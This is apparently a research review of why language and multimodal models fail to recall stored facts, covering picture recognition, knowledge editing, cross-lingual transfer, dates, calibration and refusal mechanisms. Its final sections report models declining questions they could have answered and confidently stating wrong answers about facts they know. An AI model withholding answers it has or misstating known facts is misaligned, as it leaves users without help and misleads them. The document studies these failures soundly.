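*Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2026) measured recognition separately. Its benchmark, CulturalBind, has 3,216 pictures of 1,090 foods, instruments, clothes, plants, sports and other things from 14 regions. The models had to describe each thing from its name, name it from a picture, and answer questions based on its Wikipedia page. Some questions used the name, as in "In which region is the nadaswaram commonly played at weddings?" Others showed a picture and replaced "the nadaswaram" with "this wind instrument".

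GPT-5.2 showed the sharpest contrast of the 11 models. It acceptably described 90.5% of the things from their names, but scored 44.6% for recognising them in pictures. Larger models were better mainly at describing things. From the smallest to the largest Qwen3-VL model, the description score rose by 21 points and the recognition score by less than two.

A model's score from pictures should be roughly its recognition score multiplied by its score from names, if it has to recognise a thing before it can answer a question about it and then recalls facts as well as it does from a name. For GPT-5.2, this gives 0.446 × 0.677, or 30.2%. The table compares this prediction with the results.

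| Model | Recognises from picture | Answers by name | Predicted from picture | Observed from picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 44.6% | 67.7% | 30.2% | 40.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43.1% | 52.2% | 22.5% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 36.3% | 47.1% | 17.1% | 28.1% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 25.7% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 20.1% |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 18.6% | 24.8% | 4.6% | 15.5% |

All 11 models scored 10 to 13 points higher than predicted. Failed recognition could therefore explain the whole difference between their scores with names and with pictures, and the models seem to answer some questions about things they can't name. GPT-5.2 would need to get 18% of such questions right to reach its observed score, which is plausible because a picture of musicians in South Indian dress would suggest where people play the instrument.

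The calculation does not rule out recall failures. If GPT-5.2 got 30% right on things it didn't recognise, it would need only 53% on those it did, well below its 67.7% from names. There are other reasons for caution:

- **Partial credit:** The grader gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points, so a recognition score of 44.6% does not mean that the model named 44.6% of the things. A vague answer could earn one point and still be enough for the question about the fact.
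- **Uneven knowledge:** Models probably know more about the things they recognise than about the rest, so multiplying the averages gives too low a prediction.
- **Removed questions:** The researchers removed questions that GPT-5.2 could answer without either the name or the picture. This took out that model's own lucky guesses but not those of the others, and may help explain why GPT-5.2 has the largest gap between names and pictures, at 27.5 points.

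A further test supports the view that recognition is the main problem. Gemma 3 12B scored 43.1% when a question gave only the name, 45.2% when it gave both the name and the picture, and 26.8% when it gave only the picture. Two Qwen3-VL models showed the same pattern. The pictures therefore didn't distract the models from facts they could otherwise recall.

Nikandrou and colleagues describe textual recall and visual recognition as "largely decoupled", because being able to describe something was only weakly correlated with recognising it. But ten of the 11 models scored at least twice as high on recognising things they could describe as on recognising things they couldn't. The correlation was low for GPT-5.2 partly because it could describe nearly everything, which left few failures to compare. GPT-5.2's reported scores are also inconsistent, because its overall score of 44.6% is higher than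 both its 41.0% for things it could describe and its 18.8% for the others.

It is also uncertain whether failing to recognise a nadaswaram is a recall failure. Without a picture, GPT-5.2 correctly answered 69.3% of questions about what the items look like. But someone who has read that a nadaswaram has a wooden body and a flaring bell might still be unable to tell it from similar instruments. The model may have stored the description without learning the appearance, in which case more pictures in training would help more than improving its access to what it knows.

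### Teaching a model the missing name

If a model lacks only the link between a picture and a name, supplying the link should give it access to the facts stored under that name. Nikandrou and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-VL 4B and 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using eight methods to make each model give the right name for pictures it had failed to recognise. Some of the methods fine-tune one part of the model. MEND trains a second network to predict changes to the weights, and IKE puts examples in the prompt without changing the weights.

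After a single edit taught them the name of the thing in a picture, the models named that picture correctly 84% to 100% of the time. Most methods also worked on other pictures of the same thing, with MEND reaching 63% to 86%. But the models scored only 8% to 28% on questions that required a fact about the pictured thing, and they did no better at describing its appearance in words.

The models may never have known the facts, so these low scores alone don't show that the edits failed to connect anything. The changes in individual answers are more informative. In the researchers' sample of 1,305 answers to questions with pictures, 98 went from wrong to right after the edit, 75 went from right to wrong, and 1,132 stayed the same. The new name therefore produced a net gain of only 23 correct answers.

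The researchers suggest that the edited models may produce the name in too late a layer to look up the facts, the problem that Venhoff and colleagues describe. Most methods changed the second half of the network, and three changed only its last layer. Fine-tuning the connector between the vision encoder and the language model should supply the name earlier, and it scored two to five points higher on facts about pictured things than fine-tuning the last layer did. However, it carried over to only about a quarter of the other pictures.

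An edit can also teach a model to answer "nadaswaram" to "What is this instrument called?" without changing how it represents the instrument in a picture. Similarly, in Allen-Zhu and Li's work with invented biographies, a model learned to produce a fact in one context but could not use it in another. To find out how many stored facts the edits should have made accessible, the researchers would have to test only facts that the model could give by name before the edit.

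Successive edits also interfered with one another. The researchers used six of the eight methods to edit models for one thing after another, and performance dropped sharply within 50 edits. After 250 edits to its last layer, Qwen3-VL 4B still gave the right name for 54% of the things in the most recent quarter of the edits, but only 19% of those in the earliest quarter.

### Answering every part and missing the whole

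Cultural questions often need more than one fact. *MMA-ASIA* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of 27,000 multiple-choice questions about eight Asian countries, over 79% of which require several steps. One question is when someone proposed using iron to rebuild a tower that a poem by Cui Hao made famous. The model has to identify the Yellow Crane Tower and then recall that the proposal dates from 1890, after a fire.

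The researchers took English questions that two models had answered wrongly, 232 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 271 for Qwen3-30B. They split each question into three to eight smaller ones, had the model answer those, and then asked the original question again with the model's answers in the prompt.

| Result | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At least one part wrong | 62.1% | 70.8% |
| All parts right, whole now right | 35.3% | 18.5% |
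| All parts right, whole still wrong | 2.6% | 10.7% |

Claude could therefore answer every part of 38% of the questions it had missed, and Qwen could do so for 29%. These errors resemble the compositionality gap. When the facts were in the prompt, Claude combined them correctly in 82 of 88 cases, so it had little trouble with the final step of reasoning.

Dividing a question into parts helps the model, however, by showing which facts it needs. If a later part names the Yellow Crane Tower, it also reveals the answer to an earlier one. Zheng and colleagues infer from a wrong part that the model lacked knowledge, but a wrong part does not prove this. A model that gets each part right 85% of the time, independently, would answer all of five parts correctly only 44% of the time. The model might also have stored the fact but failed to recall it.

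Qwen3-30B takes only text, so this experiment can't show whether pictures obstruct recall. The benchmark also includes 500 picture questions per country, each with a text version. In English, models averaged higher scores on the text versions, by three points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, seven for GPT-4o and nine for Claude Sonnet 4. These differences again combine failures to see the picture clearly, recognize what it shows and recall facts about it.

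A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating recall. Shown a statue of Guan Yu, a Chinese general, Qwen2.5-VL-32B identified him correctly but made up facts about him and chose the wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues had the model write a description of the picture, removed the picture and let it continue from the description. It then answered correctly. They repeated this with 50 questions that the model had answered correctly in words but wrongly from the picture, with invented facts in its reasoning. With the picture removed, it answered 19 of them correctly.

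For Guan Yu, the model had both the name and the fact, so the error was a recall failure in the strict sense. The total of 19 corrected answers is less convincing, because choosing at random among the three options the model had not picked before would have corrected about 17 of the 50. Letting the model continue from the same description with the picture still present would show whether removing the picture made the difference.

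## How language, place and historical date affect which facts are recalled

The emergency number is 112 in Spain and 911 in Mexico. In 2015 Mexico's number was 066, which 911 replaced over the next two years. A model may have stored all three numbers and still give the wrong one, because its answer depends on cues in the question. A place name or a year is a direct cue. The language of the question is a weaker one, since Spanish is spoken in both countries.

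Most research on these cues uses text alone. Researchers have studied language most closely, because they can translate a question and compare the answers.

### Facts learned in one language

In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that models had probably learned in only one language. They chose Wikipedia articles that existed in just one of 12 languages in July 2023. For example, only the German Wikipedia had an article on Tobias Meister, who dubs Brad Pitt in German. Gemini wrote questions from the articles, and people checked the questions and their translations into the other 11 languages. This produced 384 questions, each in 12 languages.

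The source language is the language of the original article. The first score is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly in both the source language and the tested language. The second is the share of questions answered correctly in the source language that the model also answers correctly in the tested language. Dividing the first score by the second gives the model's accuracy in the source language, shown in the first column below.

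| Model | Right in source language | Right in both languages | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 64% | 41.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 38.8% | 67.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 34.4% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 8.7% | 40.3% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 9% | 1.6% | 17.2% |

This benchmark tests whether a model has stored a fact by asking a question in the fact's source language, then tests whether the model can use it by asking the same question in other languages. GPT-4o failed in another language on about a third of the facts it had given correctly in the source language. The true share is slightly higher, because the scores appear to include each question in its source language, where a correct answer carries over by definition. Without those cases, the share of facts that carry over would fall from 67% to about 64% for GPT-4o and from 17% to about 10% for Olmo.

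As with the retests by Vo and colleagues, some of these failures would have occurred even if the question had been repeated in the source language, because a model's answers vary between attempts. Goldman and colleagues did not ask every question twice in the source language, so their results don't show how much of the loss is due to translation.

Chance can't explain the differences between pairs of languages, though. Gemini 2.0 Pro carried over all of its German facts into Indonesian but only 23.5% of its Portuguese facts into Japanese. German and Indonesian are unrelated, but both use the Latin alphabet. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) tested this pattern on five reasoning models, using ECLeKTic and a second set of questions about local knowledge. The study controlled for how well each model reads each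 language. A shared script raised the chance of a right answer by 12 to 13 percentage points. Once the study had accounted for script, it made no significant difference whether the two languages were related or even the same.

Larger models know more facts but carry over only a slightly larger share of them from one language to another. In the Qwen 2.5 family, a fivefold increase in size beyond 14 billion parameters raised this share by only about seven percentage points, while the number of questions answered correctly in both languages kept rising. Newer models do better overall. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each answered about 51% of the test questions correctly in both languages.

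Goldman and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash hints of increasing strength.

| What the prompt added | Right in both languages | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.5% | 62.3% |
| Advice to use knowledge from other languages | 35.3% | 64.4% |
| The name of the source language | 41.4% | 70.0% |
| The title of the source article | 47.4% | 75.8% |
| The source text | 94.3% | 96.0% |

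Naming a language helps the model recall facts, much as category names helped Tulving and Pearlstone's students recall words. The name indicates where the subject belongs without giving any facts about it. An article's title is a less reliable hint because it can give the answer away. For example, the title "Tobias Meister" answers the question of who dubs Brad Pitt in German.

The last row doesn't test recall, but it shows that the model can read a fact in one language and report it in another. *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a limit to this ability. The study gave models an English Wikipedia article and an article on the same subject in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali, then asked about facts too recent for the models to have learned. When the English article lacked the fact, closed models such as GPT-5.5 did about equally well whichever language the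 question was in, but three open models with 8 billion parameters each scored 12 to 18 points lower when it was in English. When the English article instead contained a false version of the fact, models tended to follow the article in the language of the question.

For facts in the prompt, then, language matters most when two versions conflict. The same may be true of stored facts. If Korean texts in the training data give one account of an event and English texts give another, a model could answer differently depending on the language of the question. Ki and colleagues deliberately excluded stored facts, so their results cannot show whether this happens.

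*Traveling Across Languages* (2025) introduces two tests for multimodal models. KnowRecall consists of questions in 15 languages about the culture and history of landmarks. In VisRecall, a model is given a landmark's name and describes its appearance. VisRecall covers 450 landmarks in nine languages and scores each description by how well it matches photographs. Every landmark has a Wikipedia page in all nine languages, so a model's training data probably included text about it in each of them. VisRecall therefore tests whether recall is consistent across languages, not whether knowledge learned in one language carries over to another. A poor description doesn't prove that recall failed, because a model may have stored a building's appearance but write badly in Thai or Hebrew.

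### Separate stores or a shared one

A model might store facts separately for each language, just as it seems to store the two directions of a fact separately. But more than half of the facts that the larger models could recall in the source language carried over to other languages, so their stores can't be strictly separate unless their training data also contained those facts in the other languages. That is possible for some of the facts, since an English film site could easily mention Tobias Meister even if Wikipedia has no article on him. For a small model such as Olmo 2 7B, separate stores remain a reasonable explanation.

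Alternatively, the model could store facts once, in a form shared by all languages. It would first have to map the words of the question to the shared representation of the entity, and later express the answer in the language of the question. Recall can fail at either step.

Names seem to be the main difficulty when models process a translated question. Piratla and colleagues put the source-language form of each name into the translated questions, which recovered 60% to 70% of the accuracy that Gemini 2.0 models had lost through translation. But a Hindi name in a Hebrew question also reveals which language the fact comes from, and Goldman and colleagues found that this information helps by itself, so it may account for some of the recovery.

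Bandarkar and colleagues supplied the name differently, by writing the opening of each model's thinking. They compared openings that included the key name in its original script with the same openings without it. Including the name raised accuracy by 2.1 points on average when the question and the source language used different scripts, and by 0.5 points when they shared one. This supports the same explanation, but the effect is small. In Qwen3-235B, the accuracy gap between same-script and different-script questions fell from 6.8 points to 4.1. The effect may be small because models that think already work out many of the original names without help.

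If a model cannot tell which monastery or film a transliterated name refers to, it has failed to recognise the entity, as it might with a photograph. Asking the model to identify the entity from that name would separate these cases from true recall failures, but neither study did this. Models can sometimes recall a fact even when the form of the name is unfamiliar. They correctly answered a question about Pavagadh, a Hindu pilgrimage site, in almost every language, although Piratla and colleagues found the name on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean.

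### Failures inside the model

*Paths Not Taken* studied how models produce answers in six languages, using 477 simple facts, such as the main religion of Thailand. At each layer, the researchers converted the hidden state of the prompt's last token directly into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. When Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly in Japanese, the English answer was usually the most probable at around layer 21 of 28, and the Japanese answer overtook it only in the last few layers.

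The model got only 21.3% of the answers right. In 21.7% of the errors, it had reached the right English answer in the middle layers but never converted it into the target language. *PolyFact* (2026) gives a Spanish example in which a model finds "London" but fails to produce "Londres". *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) also describes an early stage common to all languages and a later one specific to each. In the other 78.3% of the errors, the right English answer was never the top candidate, so most failures happened before the model had a correct answer to translate.

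To test whether the model lacked the facts in those failures, the researchers averaged the hidden states from prompts that began with five solved examples, then added this average to the hidden states of prompts without examples. The average was a single list of numbers used for every fact and language, so it could not contain the answers. It still raised the share of correct English answers in the middle layers. With a second list, taken from the difference between translation prompts and recall prompts, the model correctly converted 68% of its correct English answers in the last stage, up from 40%. Together the two lists raised accuracy by an average of 19 points across languages.

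The weights must therefore have contained many of the missing answers. But the first list may partly work by showing the model what kind of answer to give. A model can store the fact that Thailand's main religion is Buddhism and still complete "The main religion in Thailand is" with "very old", and five solved examples would steer it away from such replies. The facts are also elementary and the model is small, so the proportions of the two kinds of error would probably be different for rarer facts in larger models.

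### Unsteady answers

Piratla and colleagues offer a different account, in which a change of language makes the model less certain without changing which answer it favours. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answers in Hindi that Kreeda Bharti, an Indian sports organisation, dates from 1992, but in Hebrew it often gives another year. They assume that each possible answer i has a score z(i), and that the model chooses it with probability

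P(i) = exp(α × z(i)) / Σ_j exp(α × z(j))

Lowering α shifts probability from the highest-scoring answer to the others. Suppose the correct year is 1992 and, when the question is in Hindi, α × z is 4 for 1992, 2 for 1990 and 0 for 1986. The model then gives these years 87%, 12% and 2% of the time. If α is only a quarter as large in Hebrew, the shares become 51%, 31% and 19%. The model is now wrong about half the time, but 1992 is still its most common answer, so asking repeatedly would reveal it. If the model instead had a separate Hebrew store in which a different year scored highest, the most common answer would be wrong however often the question was repeated.

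To compare these possibilities, Piratla and colleagues collected ten answers to every question in every language. The differences between languages shrank as they combined more answers. They estimate that about 90% of the ECLeKTic questions, and 95% of a set of multiple-choice questions that mix languages, fit the account in which the favoured answer stays the same.

These percentages include questions that models answered correctly in both languages from the start, so the share among actual errors must be lower. For free-text answers, the researchers measured agreement by comparing numerical representations of the replies, a method that may rate two sentences as almost identical when they differ only in the year. But they checked questions that ask for a year by exact match, and on those the answers in the two languages agreed more often when the model was more confident in the source language,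 as their account predicts.

The Kreeda Bharti example is less convincing than it looks. Gemini's answers averaged 1991.7, with a spread of about eight years, which Piratla and colleagues contrast with a random guess between 1500 BC and 2024. But a model that had only identified the subject as a modern Indian organisation would also give years in the late twentieth century. When they set Gemini to always choose its most probable next token, it answered 1986 every time. They attribute this to a side effect of the setting, but it could also mean that 1992 was not the most probable answer.

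Even if the account is right, it describes only how the answers vary, and Piratla and colleagues leave the cause open. The cause could be a name in an unfamiliar script, since a weaker match with the stored entity might well make the answer less certain. The two explanations would then be compatible.

The language a model thinks in also affects which facts it recalls. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, had six models work through the ECLeKTic questions in different languages. Compared with answering directly, thinking in the language of the question added six points and thinking in English added nine. The models gained 15 points when they first considered where the fact came from and then chose a language themselves. They did slightly better this way (53.1%) than when told to use the source language (51.0%).

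If models could recall facts only in their source languages, few other instructions should have done better than the last one. Considering the fact's origin is itself useful, so the choice of language may not explain the whole advantage. Diskind and colleagues also found a gain of 16 points on a second benchmark, whose facts appear in Wikipedia in all the languages tested. A model can therefore fail to recall a fact in a language in which it has probably read it.

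### Naming a culture or leaving it implicit

Someone who asks in Turkish about a typical breakfast probably wants an answer about Turkey, even if the question doesn't mention the country. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models adapted their answers to a culture less when the language of the question was the only cue than when the question named the culture. Patching showed that both cues took effect at the same depth, with a sharp rise at layer 23 and a drop at layer 30, but that the language cue had a weaker effect.

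For each culture, the researchers then calculated a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the hidden states while the model processed a question. With the right vector, models gave local answers to questions that did not name the culture. As in *Paths Not Taken*, one vector worked for many questions, so it could not contain the individual answers. This is good evidence that the model had stored at least some of them, but it isn't conclusive for any particular answer, because the vector for Turkey could also make a model guess whatever sounds Turkish.

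An answer without local details is less clearly a recall failure. A Turkish speaker may live in Berlin, and a Spanish speaker who asks for the emergency number may be in Madrid or Mexico City. A wrong answer counts as a recall failure only if the question calls for a particular fact, and language alone often doesn't determine which one. For the emergency number, the best reply would give both numbers or ask where the person is.

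*Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests cultural knowledge in realistic situations. Its benchmark, SAGE, has 4,530 questions in Chinese and Spanish, built on about 210 concepts. One is *yuan*, a Chinese idea of fated connection that the Spanish *destino* (destiny) does not fully capture. The questions describe scenes such as a wedding, a film discussion or a food festival without naming the concept, so the model has to infer it.

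Each model answered the questions without help, then with a one-sentence definition of the concept, and then with a detailed explanation of how the cultures differ.

| Model and language | No help | Definition | Detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Chinese | 41% | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-4o, Spanish | 40% | 75% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Chinese | 38% | 82% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Chinese | 40% | 49% | 85% |
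| Llama 3 8B, Chinese | 10% | 38% | 35% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that models often have the relevant knowledge but fail to retrieve and apply it. However, SAGE does not separately test whether a model has the knowledge. A definition supplies knowledge that the model may have lacked, so even a model that had never come across *yuan* could improve after reading one. DeepSeek-R1 gained much more from the detailed explanation than from the definition, which suggests that for many questions it needed information rather than just a reminder.

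GPT-4o can very probably define most of these concepts, so the conclusion may be right for the strongest models. To test this, the researchers could ask each model to define the concepts, keep those it defines correctly, and then add only the concept's name to the scene. If the name alone improved the model's performance, that would suggest a recall failure.

True/false questions make up a fifth of the benchmark, so random guessing on those alone should earn about 10%, but the smallest Llama model scored 4% in Chinese and 3% in Spanish. Guo and colleagues counted a missing response as an error, so some of the lowest scores may mainly reflect models that did not answer in the required form.

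Models make some cultural errors even when the prompt states the relevant fact. Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*, review a study by Rao and colleagues that used short stories about social norms in 75 countries. With the norm stated in the prompt, the best model judged about 82% of the stories correctly, compared with about 95% for people, and the remaining errors can't be due to a failure to recall the norm. Plum and colleagues also cite work by Kharchenko and colleagues, in which models recognised that countries differ in their values but often failed to adjust their advice. That study comes closer to separating what a model knows from what it uses, because the researchers tested both, but advice can reasonably depend on more than a country's average values.

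### Historical dates

History questions combine all three cues. The best sources for an event may be in one language, the question names a place, and the answer depends on the period. About 18% of the ECLeKTic questions ask for a year, such as when engineers finished draining Lake Fucino in Italy (1878). Gemini 2.5 Flash gave years around 1875 with its usual settings and always 1870 when restricted to the most probable tokens. The model had evidently stored the approximate date, but exact-match scoring would give it no credit for that.

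A history benchmark with one question per fact can rank regions and centuries by difficulty, but it can't explain the ranking. Models might score poorly on medieval West Africa, for instance, because their training data contained little about it, because the relevant text was mainly in French or Arabic, or because that text spelled names differently from the questions. Repeating the questions in those languages, or with the spellings used in the training data, would distinguish the last two explanations from the first. Historians also have few specialised models to test. *Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 28 disciplines and found no dedicated reasoning models for archaeology and history.

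### Facts that change

When a fact changes, a model may store both the old and new versions. If a model gives Mexico's emergency number as 066, which is out of date, it may never have learned the new number, or it may have stored both and recalled the older one. Further questions can distinguish these cases.

| Question | Right answer | If the model stored only 066 | If it stored both |
|---|---|---|---|
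| What is the emergency number in Mexico? | 911 | 066 | 066 |
| What was it in 2015? | 066 | 066 | 066 |
| What was it in 2020? | 911 | 066 | 911 |
| Which number replaced 066? | 911 | A guess | 911 |

The third question is the most useful, because the year selects the newer fact without mentioning the older one. A correct answer could still be a guess, since 911 is also the emergency number in the United States. Asking about a country that has kept its own number would show how readily the model defaults to 911.

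Huang and colleagues suggested delayed updating as one cause of poor recall, but the example shows how poor recall could arise without any delay. A language model learns roughly how often one piece of text follows another. If its training data contains 900 undated sentences that give the Mexican number as 066 and 100 that give it as 911, it should answer 911 only about 10% of the time, even though it has stored both. Dated sentences would help, because the model could connect each number with the years it was in use. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* found that including a year in the question can lead a model to give the answer for that year. Questions about the present usually contain no year, so the model is more likely to give the answer that appears more often in its training data.

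The most relevant experiment with multimodal models tests facts the models had not learned, rather than their recall of stored facts. Jiang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Large Multimodal Models Confront Evolving Knowledge*, collected 9,422 news items and new Wikipedia entries from 2024 onwards for a benchmark called MMEVOKE. They chose two models from 2023, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat, because these could not have learned the facts. For example, when shown a picture of a Xiaomi SU7 and asked who makes the car, a model answered Porsche. The researchers then tried several ways of supplying the new facts.

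| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen-VL-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No new information | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| Fine-tuning all weights on the new facts | 18.0% | 10.2% |
| Best method of retrieving relevant articles | 40.7% | 32.8% |
| The necessary text in the prompt | 56.1% | 49.0% |

Fine-tuning helped little, and the models often failed even when given the necessary text. GPT-4.1 scored only 75% with it. The marking may exaggerate these failures, because an answer counted as right only if it contained the reference answer word for word. GPT-4.1 scored 84% on a measure that gives credit for shared words.

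These results show that adding facts to a finished model is hard, but they provide little evidence about delayed updating. The models started without the new facts, and many items concern things that did not exist before, so no older answer competed with the new one. The Xiaomi SU7, for example, has only ever had one maker. Jiang and colleagues mention a text benchmark, EvoWiki, that separates facts that have changed from facts that are entirely new. A test of delayed updating needs changed facts and a check that the model can give the newer answer when the question includes a date.

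It is also unclear whether fine-tuning failed to store the facts or stored them in a form that the model could not use to answer the questions. In training, each fact came with one picture and one summary, while the test used a different picture and a specific question. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored facts but could not use them to answer questions when they were trained on only one version of each biography. Giving the fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 the first half of a training summary to complete would show whether it had also stored the facts.

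## Confidence and the decision to answer

A model asked for Mexico's emergency number can reply 911, 066 or "I'm not sure". "I'm not sure" is appropriate if the model has stored neither number, but if it has stored 911, the user misses an answer the model could have given. A wrong number does more harm when the model states it confidently. Researchers have therefore studied what makes a model answer or decline, and whether its confidence shows which answers are wrong.

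### Measuring calibration

Researchers measure a model's confidence by the probability it gives its answer, the percentage it writes when asked, or how often it repeats the answer over several attempts. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this with weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain.

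Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model departs from this. Researchers sort its answers into bins by confidence and calculate

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers:

| Average confidence in bin | Answers | Right | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
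| 90% | 50 | 35 (70%) | 20 points | 10 points |
| 60% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 0 points | 0 points |
| 30% | 20 | 8 (40%) | 10 points | 2 points |

The ECE is 12 percentage points, or 0.12. Most of it comes from overconfidence in the top bin.

A low ECE doesn't mean that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. This model got 61% of its answers right, so if it had reported 61% confidence every time, its ECE would have been zero, but nobody could have used its confidence to decide which answers to distrust. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 50%.

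Training to predict text tends to produce good calibration, because a systematically overconfident model could predict text better by lowering its probabilities. Later training has other goals. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

### How a model treats a name as known

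Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked inside Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters for signals that an entity is familiar. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each direction d is called a feature, and its strength, a, is zero for most features at any one token. The researchers asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

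Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, whatever the type of entity. The features that best separated the two were in the middle layers. One feature for unknown entities was active on "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men", but not on the real names.

To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the hidden states of the chat version, which its developers had trained to decline some questions. Adding the unknown-entity feature made the smaller model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, while removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline far fewer. Adding the known-entity feature led the model to make up facts about Wilson Brown, a fictitious basketball player. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

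The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before it had learned to decline questions. Later training therefore seems to have linked refusal to a signal the model already had.

The same signal can interfere with recall. Adding the unknown-entity feature at a famous name reduced attention to the name in later layers during retrieval of a fact about it. A model that misclassifies a familiar entity as unfamiliar could therefore fail to retrieve a stored fact, as well as being more likely to decline to answer. However, the researchers added the feature at about twice the size of the normal hidden state, so the result doesn't show how often the signal blocks recall in ordinary use.

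Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", but when a user asked which sport Batkin plays, it replied that it could find no record of him.

The researchers found "can't answer" features that appear to be active by default when a user asks a question. Unfamiliar names strengthen them, while features for known entities and known answers suppress them. This suppression lets the model answer "Basketball" for Michael Jordan. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features in the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified".

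This account is incomplete. The changes had to be large compared with the features' normal strength, and switching on the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### Familiar names and withheld facts

A model can recognise an entity without being able to recall the particular fact a user wants. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. His name had weakly activated some of the same known-entity features as the Jordan question. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Recognising the name had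 apparently helped to switch off the refusal.

When asked to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, the model declined. The experiment did not test whether the model had stored the title of any of his papers, so we cannot tell whether it should have answered.

Models sometimes withhold facts they have stored, as Tao and colleagues showed by blocking the reply "unsure". This raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy from 19.1% to 25.4% on questions about popular films, but only from 4.3% to 4.9% on questions about the rarest films. Gemini 1.5 Pro tends to call linked items in MM-OPERA "unrelated", which may also hide some facts it could have used.

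Models with similar scores can differ greatly in how readily they decline. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about entities in a database, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of the entities correctly. Llama described 30.0% incorrectly and Gemma 58.7%, so Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma about 3%.

*KGHaluBench* treats Gemma's and Llama's equal scores as a sign that they know the same amount. But Gemma attempted nearly every question, while Llama declined some that it might have got right. If Llama had correctly answered a fifth of the questions it declined, its score would have been six points higher. The problem is greater for GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which each declined about half of the questions. Requiring them to answer every question would show how many of the declined ones they could have got right.

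### Confident errors about known facts

Low confidence would be a useful warning if models were unsure whenever they failed to recall something. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that models made confidently. They asked Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each trivia question six times and counted a fact as known if all six answers were right. About 66% of the questions in the TriviaQA dataset and 31% in the Natural Questions dataset met this standard.

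They then put other text before the known questions. Some versions told the model to be accurate, some imitated a hesitant user, and others resembled ordinary requests for help. Depending on the model, dataset and wording, the models now got 4% to 14% of the known facts wrong. The errors in this table followed instructions to be truthful:

| Question | First answer | Answer after the instruction |
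|---|---|---|
| What is the national animal of Greenland? | Polar bear | Arctic fox |
| Which ocean is the Java Trench part of? | Indian Ocean | Pacific Ocean |
| What is a solid with five flat faces called? | Pentahedron | Pentagon |

These are recall failures, because the same model had just given the right answer. But some may have happened simply because the prompt included three solved examples in the first test and only one in the second.

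The test for known facts also counts some weak preferences as knowledge. Five of the six answers were sampled at a setting that in effect squares each answer's probability and rescales the results. If a model gives one answer a 70% probability and another 30%, it would then produce the first about 84% of the time, and in all five samples 43% of the time. A small change of wording could reverse such a weak preference. But these reversals should produce hesitant errors, and many of the errors were not hesitant.

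Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways:

- **Probability:** the probability of the answer's first token.
- **Margin:** the difference between that probability and the next highest.
- **Semantic entropy:** how widely repeated answers spread over different meanings.

For each measure, the threshold for "certain" was the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts had scores above this threshold.

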